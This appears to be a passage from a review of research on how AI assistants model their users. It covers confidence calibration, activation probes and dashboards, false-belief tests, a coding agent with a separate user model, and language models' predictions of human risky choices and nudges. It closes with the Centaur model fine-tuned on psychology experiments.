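The program asks the language model for the confidence score, a number from 1 to 10. Zhang and Soh use token probabilities instead, but Shaikh and colleagues found that these were often too high. The program then searches for older propositions on the same subject, and the model rewrites them in light of the new one. In an example from Shaikh and colleagues, "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing" has a confidence of 6. After the user sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the proposition becomes "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. No formula determines how much the score changes. The model also rates how quickly each proposition will go out of date, since debugging code takes days and a doctorate takes years.

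To test the propositions' accuracy, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people feed their last 200 emails to the program. Each person then judged ten propositions from the full program and ten from each of two cut-down versions. They judged 76 per cent of the full program's propositions correct, compared with 73 and 74 per cent for the other two. Every proposition with the highest confidence was correct. In a second study, five people ran the program on their screens for five days and judged 79 per cent of its propositions correct.

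Shaikh and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17 on emails and 0.28 on screenshots. Without the search for older propositions, it scored 0.36 on emails. The researchers call the system well calibrated and attribute most of the error to confidence scores that were too low.

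These scores are unimpressive, because a program could do about as well by giving every proposition the same confidence. If 76 per cent of the propositions are true, a constant confidence of 0.76 scores 0.18, almost the same as the full system. A constant 0.5 scores 0.25, which is better than the 0.28 on screenshots. The system's confidence ratings can still pick out the safest propositions, but an assistant that used them as probabilities would ask too many questions. In the earlier flight example, booking without asking is worthwhile when the assistant is more than 86 per cent sure. If it reports a confidence of 0.7 in preferences that it gets right 95 per cent of the time, it will ask the traveller every time, even though booking without asking would be better.

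The accuracy figures also leave out whatever the program failed to notice, and they give an obvious fact the same weight as a hard inference. One participant's program treated a phishing email as a sign of the participant's interests, with fairly high confidence. Receiving an email is poor evidence of what a person wants, because the recipient didn't choose it. The five people in the screen study were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances, because few others would let such a program watch their screens.

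An assistant built on the propositions did give some good help. It planned one participant's move across the country, using the budget, the moving date and messages to a roommate, half of which were not in English. Participants rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Another fifth were on the right track but failed when the assistant tried to carry them out.

Asking users to check the propositions works badly for false beliefs. If the program wrote that the traveller wrongly thinks the conference opens at noon, she might well mark the proposition as incorrect, because she is sure it does.

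### Reading a user model from activations

A chatbot may also represent information about its user that it never writes down. As a language model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that predicts something from these numbers. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

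In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, to predict the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The training data were 13,900 conversations in which a language model played a user with an assigned attribute. The best probes were right on 94 to 98 per cent of the conversations held out for testing.

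Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed these readings during a chat and let the user change them. When the user changes a reading, the program adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activations as it writes. They tested this with 30 questions per attribute, generating one answer to each question for each of two contrasting users. GPT-4 could tell which answer belonged to which user in at least 93 per cent of cases. When they asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

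With 19 real users, the readings of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time after six turns. Guessing "adult", "college" and "female" for everyone would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time, because all the participants had a degree, at least 17 were in the probe's "adult" age band, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, the readings were less accurate for women (58.6 per cent) than for men (70.4 per cent).

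The probes' high scores on role-played conversations are also hard to interpret. The role-played users had been told to reveal who they were, so the text already contained the answer. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the text of those conversations rather than the activations, and it was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time, about as often as the probes. Garg concludes that the probe scores can neither establish nor rule out a user model inside the language model.

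The dashboard's controls are better evidence than its readings, because altering the activations did alter the answers. But this shows only that changing the activations can affect the answers, not that the model normally relies on them. *It's How You Ask* (2026) gives an example of information that a model holds without using. Probes could detect with up to 72 per cent accuracy whether a request ended with a man's or a woman's name, yet the name had no effect on the response. Writing style associated with gender was much easier to detect from the activations, and it did affect the response.

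Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, look for the part of a language model's activations that carries the model's own view of the user. One copy of the model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as education, income and intent. A second copy gets only the questions. The researchers compress the first copy's activations into 128 numbers, add these to the second copy's activations, and adjust the compression until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. Because the second copy never sees the conversation, the information it needs about the user must be in those 128 numbers.

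They did this with three small open models, using real chats and a set of adversarial prompts. To compare their method with earlier work, they also trained probes on 15,000 requests that opened with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar requests, on a scale where 1 is best, but only between 0.39 and 0.43 on the natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored at least 0.70 there. Probes trained on explicit cues are therefore a poor guide to what a model infers about users from ordinary conversation.

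Changing the 128 numbers also changed the models' answers about the user. In Llama 3.1, this switched the answer to the intended one in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent when Holmov and colleagues altered the activations directly. But it also changed 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes, so someone who corrects one reading on a dashboard may change others without noticing.

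Only about 20 per cent of the content of these user models varied from user to user. The rest described a default user who was male, European and on a middle income. Confidence in most of these assumptions was low, and the assumptions may reflect the particular chats that the researchers chose. Holmov and colleagues also checked their results against the model's own answers, not against facts about the people in the chats, so the results show how to find out what a model assumes about its user but not how often it is right.

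### False beliefs

Theory of mind includes knowing that another person can believe something false. Psychologists test this in children with a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, and a child who says "the box" gives the marble's real location instead of where Sally believes it is. A good test also includes a version in which Sally sees Anne move the marble, because otherwise anyone who always names the first place would pass.

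Suppose the organisers of the traveller's conference move the opening from noon to nine, and their email lands in her spam folder. A false-belief test would check whether a model can tell that she still thinks the conference opens at noon. An assistant also has to use that belief to predict that she will ask for the flight that lands at eleven, and act on the prediction by telling her about the change before it books anything. A model can pass the test and still fail at these later steps, which are the ones that matter to her.

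The argument over language models began in early 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave them stories like Sally's. In the version of the study he published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of 40 tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. It got credit for a task only if it answered all eight variants correctly, including some in which the person knew the truth. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, showed that such results could be fragile. In one of his stories, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that a person looking at it would think it contained chocolate.

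In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and hints, but worse at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. It would not commit to the answer that the speaker didn't know. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it usually chose correctly. An equally cautious assistant might have enough evidence that the traveller missed the email and still not act on it.

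SimpleToM, a set of short stories by Yuling Gu and colleagues from the same year, directly tests whether a model can predict what people will do from what they believe. In one story, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the till. GPT-4o was right more than 95 per cent of the time about whether people like Mary knew of the problem, but only about half the time about what they would do next, such as pay or report the mould. It did even worse at judging whether their behaviour was reasonable. Reminding the model of its earlier answer about what the person knew removed most of the gap, which means it had mostly failed to apply what it had already inferred.

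Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests of theory of mind measure whether a model can predict a partner's behaviour, when what matters to the partner is whether the model adapts to it. They found that many open models predicted a partner well but responded poorly, even when the partner followed a very simple rule. Jared Moore and colleagues, also in 2025, tested people and OpenAI's o1-preview on a game in which a player had to persuade someone by choosing which facts to reveal. o1-preview did better than people when the game supplied what the other side knew and wanted, but worse when players had to find this out first. For an assistant, this suggests that the difficulty was in asking what the person knew and wanted rather than in planning with the answer.

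Newer models may well close some of these gaps, but a high score on false-belief stories like the one about Sally would not be enough to show it. Such stories have been in print for decades, so a model may have learned the pattern of the answer. It is harder to predict real behaviour correctly from a learned pattern, and in the game that Zhang, Ma and colleagues studied in 2026, language models trusted players' announcements too much.

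### A coding assistant with a separate user model

If a language model uses what it knows about a person only when something prompts it to, a designer can add a component that does so. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for software engineering. One agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, writes the code. A second agent maintains a model of the developer and does no coding. At any point, the coding agent can send the second agent a question and the conversation so far, and receive suggestions about what the developer probably wants.

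The second agent has a memory with three levels. The lowest holds complete records of past sessions. The middle level holds an analysis of each session, including what the developer intended and which coding habits showed up. The top level summarizes the developer's preferences and style across sessions, and the agent always sees this summary. The agent consults the lower two levels when needed and updates the memory after each session.

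To test the design, Zhou and colleagues derived 15 developer profiles from 453 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They paired the profiles with 500 known software faults and rewrote each fault's description as a vague request. GPT-5 played the developer, following one of the profiles. For example, a simulated developer who liked short exchanges would answer only one question and might refuse to answer if the agent asked too many. The agents could consult a history of 20 earlier sessions with the same developer.

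The results below are with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code. Satisfaction is the simulated developer's rating from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Faults fixed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 18.1% | 2.57 |
| Coding agent that searches past sessions itself | – | 3.09 |
| Coding agent with a separate user model | 59.7% | 3.62 |

(The introduction to the same work gives the two fix rates as 57.4 and 13.5 per cent, which is also a large gap.) Access to the records alone did not produce the gain. With the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, letting the coding agent search past sessions lowered the share of faults fixed from 18.7 to 14.4 per cent. In a trial with 100 faults, a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent that handled both the code and the user model fixed 27 per cent.

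The improvement may not have come from understanding the developer's preferences. The tests for whether a fault was fixed came from the original software projects and did not check anybody's preferred style. The simulated developer had the full description of the fault and hints about the solution, and the user model probably helped the coding agent get this information from a developer who disliked questions. On a related benchmark without personal histories, the second agent still raised the share of faults fixed from 51.9 to 63.4 per cent, so some of its value comes from having another model interpret the request.

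The extra agent, which modelled the user, added about 17 cents to a session that cost $1.08 when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Running it on GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, added only 2 cents, and the two agents still fixed 38 of the 100 faults in a sample.

Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system for three weeks in their own work. The developers accepted 74 per cent of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12 per cent after changes. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers do not claim that the developers worked faster. A developer may also accept a suggestion, such as a reminder to keep edits small, because it is harmless. The researchers examined 50 suggestions in detail and found that the system did well with moderately vague requests and poorly with those that gave it almost no information. Its confidence was usually 90 to 95 per cent for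 suggestions that developers accepted and often around 70 per cent for those they rejected.

In this system, "theory of mind" means modeling the developer's goals, preferences and intentions. Neither the benchmark nor the field study tested whether the agent notices when a developer is mistaken, for example about what a piece of code does. An agent that models only preferences would follow the developer's preferred style but still carry out a request based on such a mistake.

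## Predicting what people will choose

An assistant can know what a traveller wants and still not know which ticket she will buy. People pay more for travel insurance than it returns on average, and some of the same people play the lottery. Predicting such choices requires a forward model of how people actually decide. Liu and colleagues tested whether language models have one.

### Choices between gambles

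Psychologists like to study decisions with gambles because anyone can calculate a gamble's expected value. Liu and colleagues call a choice rational if it has the higher expected value. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people depart from this rule. People take risks for a small chance of a gain but avoid them when a gain is likely. With losses, they avoid risks when the chance of a loss is small and take them when a loss is likely.

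The human data came from choices13k, a dataset that Binz and Schulz used for fine-tuning. People chose between two gambling machines, and at least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems in which people saw all the probabilities and learned how their choices turned out.

Language models from 2024 did three tasks: predicting which machine a person would choose, predicting what percentage of people would choose each machine, and choosing a machine themselves as a participant would. In each task, they either answered at once or used chain of thought. The table shows rank correlations for predictions of one person's choice, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

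| Model | With people's choices, answering at once | With people's choices, chain of thought | With expected value, answering at once | With expected value, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

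People's real choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. With chain of thought, every model predicted that people would pick the machine with the higher expected value more consistently than that. GPT-4o's predictions had a mean squared difference of 0.028 from this rule. Because it gave a single answer to each problem, it predicted the machine with the lower expected value in about 3 per cent of them. For people's choices, the mean squared difference was 0.258. That figure is consistent with one calculated from the majority's choice in each problem, so the majority seem to have picked the machine with the lower expected value in about a quarter of them.

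Without chain of thought, the models' predictions did not closely match either people's choices or the rule. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4 Turbo's predictions in this condition. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually predicted that people would weigh probabilities correctly, but sometimes ignored the probabilities.

Chain of thought raised the correlation with people's choices, but it made the probabilities worse for three of the four models tested both ways. GPT-4 Turbo's mean squared error rose from 0.137 to 0.160. A model that reasons its way to the same answer every time in effect predicts that everyone will choose alike, but real people split. The models' answers gave some indication of which machine was more popular, but an assistant that used them as probabilities would have done worse than one that always predicted an even split. The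 errors and correlations together imply that the human percentages varied between problems with a standard deviation of a little over 0.2, so always predicting an even split would have given a mean squared error of about 0.05, less than half that of the best language model on this task.

Asking for percentages directly helped a little. GPT-4 Turbo's error with chain of thought fell to 0.120, and its predictions still correlated with expected value at 0.85.

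Describing the person made almost no difference to GPT-4o's predictions. For men and women of various ages, its predictions with chain of thought correlated with expected value at 0.96 or 0.97 and with real choices at 0.53 to 0.55. Liu and colleagues then asked it what a monkey would choose. The correlation with expected value fell to 0.87, and the correlation with real people's choices rose to 0.63. GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational choices, but did not do so when the prompt described a person.

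The experiment has two weaknesses. The prompt told the models that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages them to calculate expected value. It also described a pay rule under which the option with the higher expected value is sometimes the worse choice. Participants received 10 per cent of what they won as a bonus and paid nothing if they lost. Suppose one machine gives $10 for certain and the other gives $30 or takes $20 with equal probability. The certain $10 has the higher expected value, but it pays a bonus of $1, while the gamble pays $1.50 on average. The comparison counts someone who takes the gamble as irrational, even though she has understood the rule. GPT-4o's answers followed expected value nearly every time, although its prompt included the same rule.

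### Inferring preferences from choices

Liu and colleagues also tested how well models infer preferences from choices, using an experiment that Alan Jern and colleagues published in 2017. People ranked 47 choices that somebody else had made between bags of sweets by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, such as the black one. If the chooser took a bag with only a black sweet in it and left a bag with four other colours, she probably likes black sweets a lot. If there was only one bag, her choice shows nothing about what she likes. In another version, the bags held electric shocks, and the chooser had to accept one.

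The language models compared all 1,081 possible pairs of choices, and the choices were ranked by their number of wins. GPT-4o's ranking for sweets correlated with the human ranking at 0.97 with chain of thought and 0.65 without it. For shocks, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.51.

Jern and colleagues had found that people make these inferences almost exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes when the forward model is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The expected utility of the black sweet, calculated this way, had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking for sweets and 0.95 with GPT-4o's.

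GPT-4o predicted people's choices badly but interpreted them almost exactly as other people do. Both results can hold because people also expect others to be more rational than they really are, and GPT-4o's predictions seem to match that expectation.

A language model can seem human to a judge and still be a poor model of the user. Suppose it predicts that a traveller will take the cheaper of two similar flights, and a developer asks reviewers whether this is plausible. They approve because they would have predicted the same, but she books with the airline she always uses. To find out whether the model predicts her choices, the developer needs records of what she and people like her booked. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, one to meet people's expectations and one to match their behaviour.

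However, the two experiments are less closely linked than they appear, because they use "rational" differently. In the gambles it means valuing a gamble at its average payout, while in the sweets task it means only that people tend to choose what they like, which is a much safer assumption. Someone who buys too much insurance can still be consistent in choosing sweets. The inverse task also doesn't show that GPT-4o's inferences were correct, because they were compared with other people's inferences rather than with the chooser's real tastes.

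Liu and colleagues also did not ask people to predict the choices in choices13k. The nearest evidence they cite is a 2006 study in which David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people to predict others' choices between gambles. People correctly predicted whether others would seek or avoid risk, but expected them to be closer to indifferent about risk than they really were. GPT-4o makes the same kind of error, but nobody has measured whether the two errors are the same size.

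### What models choose for themselves

Most later studies ask language models what they would choose themselves, but a user model has to predict what somebody else will choose, which is a different skill. A strong chess player can find the best move and also foresee that a beginner will miss it. Similarly, a language model that always takes the better gamble might correctly predict that the traveller won't take it.

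In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's answers correlated with expected value almost equally when it predicted a person's choice (0.94) and when it chose as a participant (0.93). A model's own choices are therefore a clue to how it will predict people's choices, though a weak one for newer models with different training.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, follow expected value very closely in their own choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99 per cent of the time when its expected value was higher than a guaranteed amount and 3 per cent of the time when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, at 84 and 11 per cent. GPT-5.2 showed a preference for safety only when the two options were worth the same, gambling 28 per cent of the time.

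In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, more closely. They varied the difference in expected value between a gamble and a sure amount, and fitted a curve to how often the model gambled. With reasoning switched on, it changed abruptly from refusing the gamble to accepting it near the point where the two expected values were equal. It weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated and gave losses hardly more weight than gains but, like people, it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones.

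Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on variants of three pairs of gambles. The choices of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 correlated with expected value at 0.86 to 1. No leading model's choices correlated with people's at more than 0.42. People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the option with the higher expected value. The gap between models and people would therefore probably be smaller on more ordinary choices.

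The same study compared open models that differ mainly in their training, and training in mathematical reasoning seemed to make models choose less like people. Using a model without that training would not solve the problem. The conversational models were only slightly more like people, and their answers depended far more than people's did on the order of the options and on whether the wording described gains or losses.

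Following expected value also leads to odd behaviour when players choose how much to bet. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 120 people a task in which a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Players saw how many boxes were each colour and bet part of their points on the colour of the box that held the coin. People bet cautiously when the split was six to four and raised their bets as the odds improved, while OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 per cent of their points at every split. If these two models based their predictions about the traveller on their own betting, they would predict that she accepts a doubtful connection as readily as a safe one.

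The models also differ less from each other in their attitudes to risk than people do. According to *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models clustered in a narrow part of that range. Asking several models instead of one would therefore not reproduce the variety among users.

### Preferences and beliefs

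In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave classic psychology questions to four families of models, comparing older models with newer ones and small models with large ones. Their results seem at first to contradict those for reasoning models. Some questions concerned preferences. For example, most people who have just received $1,000 would rather have another $500 for certain than an even chance of $1,000 more, but most people who have just received $2,000 would rather take an even chance of losing $1,000 than lose $500 for certain. The possible final amounts are the same in both cases, so expected utility theory does not allow this pair of choices.

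On such questions, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions, and Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. On questions about beliefs, such as how to update an estimate after new evidence, the newer and larger models answered more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models were common. Bini and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences became more human because developers trained them on people's ratings of their answers, and that their beliefs became more accurate because of more data and computing power. Later training in mathematical reasoning may have reversed the trend in preferences, which would reconcile the results, but no study has asked models from both periods the same questions.

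The result for beliefs matters whenever an assistant's user makes a predictable mistake. When models forecast the next values of a random series, several small ones overestimated how long recent movements would last, as people do, while their larger counterparts were more accurate. An assistant that predicts an investor's choices from its own accurate forecast will miss that she will buy after prices have risen. But a model can predict a person's false belief even when it has the correct information, as GPT-4 did in stories like the one about Sally.

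Language models that stand in for people can also be less rational than those people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports on models as participants in experiments from operations management, including one that measured how strongly forecasters react to new information. In a stable environment, where the ideal reaction is 0, people reacted at 0.59 and GPT-4 at 0.16. In an unstable environment, where the ideal is 0.94, people reacted at 0.89 and GPT-4 at 0.33. GPT-4 reacted less than people in both, which looked like better judgement in the stable environment and worse judgement in the unstable one.

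### Context and nudges

Expected value says nothing about the setting in which somebody chooses, but the setting affects what people buy. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models on this with 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of a product. They use jam to explain the idea. In an organic farm shop people tend to see jam as a treat, and in a convenience store as a staple. The value of a jar with quality q and price p is

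u = α_Q·q − α_P·p

where α_Q and α_P are the attention that the buyer gives to quality and price. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, thinking of jam as a treat raises α_Q relative to α_P. The buyer then cares more about quality and less about price, and is more likely to take the expensive jar.

Every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. To find out why, Sun and colleagues varied the prices and the quality of the descriptions in small steps and measured how each model's preference responded, which they could do for ten of the models and five kinds of cue. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both less sensitivity to price and more sensitivity to quality, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each sensitivity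 had moved up or down at random.

The models therefore chose as people do, but did not weigh price and quality as people should according to the theory. An assistant with this flaw could predict that the traveller will buy the better jam at the farm shop, but misjudge how far the price could rise before she puts it back. However, Sun and colleagues took the human pattern from theory and earlier research rather than giving people the same 140,000 choices. Chain of thought did not reliably make the models less sensitive to context, and sometimes made them more sensitive.

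Language models can also be too easy to steer. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that influences a choice without removing any option, such as marking one as the default. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models a game in which players choose between baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden, and players give up points to look at each item. In some rounds, the game offered the basket with the most prizes as a default, which players could accept or decline.

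The default was usually a good choice and raised people's average score from 161 to 175 points. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku all scored exactly 179.54 with the default, which is consistent with accepting it every time. Suggestions and cheaper information about certain prizes also influenced the models more than they influenced people. Examples of real people's games made some models gather information more like people do, but neither the examples nor chain of thought eliminated the models' greater sensitivity to nudges.

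These were again the models' own choices, and none of the models is recent. If the same tendency carries over to prediction, an assistant will expect the traveller to accept whatever seat the airline has preselected. Lowering β in the Boltzmann formula would make all her predicted choices more random, but it would not correct the excess weight the model gives to this one feature of the page.

### Predicting the decisions of individuals

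*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) comes closer to what a user model has to do. The researchers had 1,648 people talk with a chatbot and then make one of six classic decisions. Three tested framing, the effect of describing the same options differently, for instance by giving the distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes. The other three tested status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the option described as the current arrangement. The researchers then gave language models each person's age, sex and other background details, along with the conversation up to the decision, and compared the model's choice with the person's.

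The table shows results for GPT-4.1. The effect sizes come from people who had a simple conversation first, and from the plainest version of the prompt. They measure how far the wording shifted choices, on a scale from 0 to about 3.14. An effect of 0.46 could be a shift from 39 to 61 per cent, and one of 2.78 a shift from 1 to 99 per cent.

| Decision | Accuracy from the problem alone | Accuracy with background and conversation | Effect of wording on people | Effect of wording on GPT-4.1 |
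|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice between two plans | 52% | 60% | 0.21 | 1.77 |
| Choice of restaurant | 47% | 48% | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Public transport or car | 34% | 63% | 0.23 | 2.22 |
| Budget allocation | 72% | 72% | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| Investment | 28% | 76% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Job offer | 61% | 53% | 0.46 | 2.78 |

GPT-4.1 usually predicted the direction of the effect correctly but greatly exaggerated its size. The wording of the job offer changed some people's choices but nearly all of GPT-4.1's answers. As with the gambles, the model captured the tendency but missed how much people differ, although here the tendency was a bias rather than a rational rule.

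The conversation seems to improve two of the predictions a great deal, but not by giving the model information about the person. Accuracy hardly changed when Pilli and Nallur replaced everything the participants had said with random text. Including a conversation probably changed how the model treated the problem in general. An assistant that relied on such predictions would have no better information about the traveller after talking with her.

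Pilli and Nallur checked whether GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 showed a bias in the same cases as people, across the six decisions after simple and after demanding conversations. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4.1 matched people in 75 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 33 per cent. Always answering "biased" would have scored 50 per cent, because people showed a bias in half of the cases. Telling the models to be highly susceptible to bias raised GPT-5's score to 67 per cent but lowered GPT-4.1's to 58 per cent, because GPT-4.1 then showed biases where people had none.

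Even this test mixes predicting with choosing. The prompt had the model answer in the person's place, as a participant in a study, so a wrong answer may reflect the model's own preference as much as its view of the person. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, includes the choices13k gambles but also has the model answer as an American worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

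Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Liu and colleagues' prediction task with the reasoning models of 2026. The closest recent evidence on predicting other people's decisions comes from the cooperation game described earlier. The models in that game relied too heavily on players' announcements, which is a different error from overestimating how much people calculate. Researchers can try to reduce such errors by fine-tuning a model on records of real choices, but prompting a current model to think harder about the user may well make its predictions less like what she would choose.

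## Training language models on records of human behaviour

Prompted models predicted choices that were too rational, too sensitive to wording and too uniform. Fine-tuning on records of real choices could in principle correct all three errors, because it penalises a model for every wrong probability.

Suppose 60 of 100 travellers take a direct flight and 40 take a cheaper indirect one, and nothing in the records distinguishes the two groups. Training usually penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what each person did. If the model gives the direct flight a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 0.01 for each of the 60 and 4.6 for each of the 40, an average of 1.85. If it gives the direct flight 0.6, the average is 0.67, the lowest possible. Training that lowers the average penalty therefore moves the model's predictions towards the rates at which people choose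 each option.

### How Centaur was trained

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on a much wider range of behaviour than the gambles in choices13k. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments on memory, learning, planning and decision-making. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text by hand, with one document for each participant's whole session. Each document gives the instructions and then describes, trial by trial, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what they got for it.

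They started from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Adjusting all of them is expensive, so the researchers left them fixed and trained small additions called adapters. Most of a language model consists of tables of numbers, W, that multiply an input X. With an adapter, the output Y becomes

Y = XW + α·X·L₁·L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are two much thinner tables and α sets how much the correction counts. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. L₁ then has 8,192 rows and 8 columns, L₂ has 8 rows and 8,192 columns, and together they hold about 131,000. Across the whole model, the adapters added 0.15 per cent to the number of parameters, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

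The model reads the full document but is penalised only for badly predicting the participant's responses. In one experiment, where people decide whether to plant trees of varying leafiness in two gardens, the model is penalised for badly predicting whether the person plants the tree, but not for badly predicting which tree comes next. Without this restriction, much of the training would go into learning how experimenters word their instructions. Binz and colleagues made only one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training data that do not hold for new data.

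### How well it predicts

In each experiment, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, the penalty from the example above, averaged over responses. A score of 0 would mean the model had predicted every response with certainty, and guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, which is equivalent to giving each response a probability of 0.64. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.56.

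The table compares Centaur with Llama and with cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists have built for particular tasks. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the 160 experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | varies |
| Known task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Choice among three options with unknown payouts | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
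| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – | – |

The specialised cognitive models covered most of the 160 experiments, and Centaur outperformed them in all but one of those. However, the cognitive models used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could read a participant's earlier choices and pick up her habits. The comparison is therefore uneven as a test of psychological theories, but an assistant usually has a record of its user's earlier choices too.

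The other three rows show how far the training carries over to new experiments. The known task is the two-step task, in which a person picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then picks an alien there who may hand over treasure. Psych-101 contains this version, and the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The choice among three options was new, but Psych-101 has similar games with two options and with more than three.

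On these new tasks, the cognitive models used parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data. On the task with three options, they did hardly better than guessing, so Centaur's advantage over them proves little. The comparison on the two-step task is stronger. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cognitive model fitted to other people doing this task scored 0.588, still clearly worse than Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better).

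The result on logical reasoning is the weakest. Fine-tuning improved on Llama's score, but Centaur may still have done slightly worse than a program that gave every answer the same probability. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers. If every response was a choice among five, that program would score 1.61.

All these scores are for predicting the next response from the person's real history. To plan several steps ahead, an assistant has to run the model on its own predictions, where small errors can accumulate, as they did for the imitation models in Minecraft. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way in three experiments. In the two-step task, some simulated participants repeated whatever had been rewarded, some planned using their knowledge of where each ship goes, and others mixed the two, much as real participants do. So, at least in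 this task, Centaur had learned how people vary as well as how they behave on average. A smaller version, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, predicted well near its training data but less reliably on new experiments.

### Prediction and explanation

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and most of the criticism is about that ambition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and that Centaur proposes none. If its predictions had been poor, nobody could have said which idea about the mind was wrong. A theory of memory also rules out some behaviour, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes, whereas Centaur could learn to predict that behaviour if it were in the training data.

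*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) adds that Centaur's 160 tasks are really one task, which is to continue a story about somebody taking part in an experiment. Centaur could still be very good at continuing such stories even if this argument is right.

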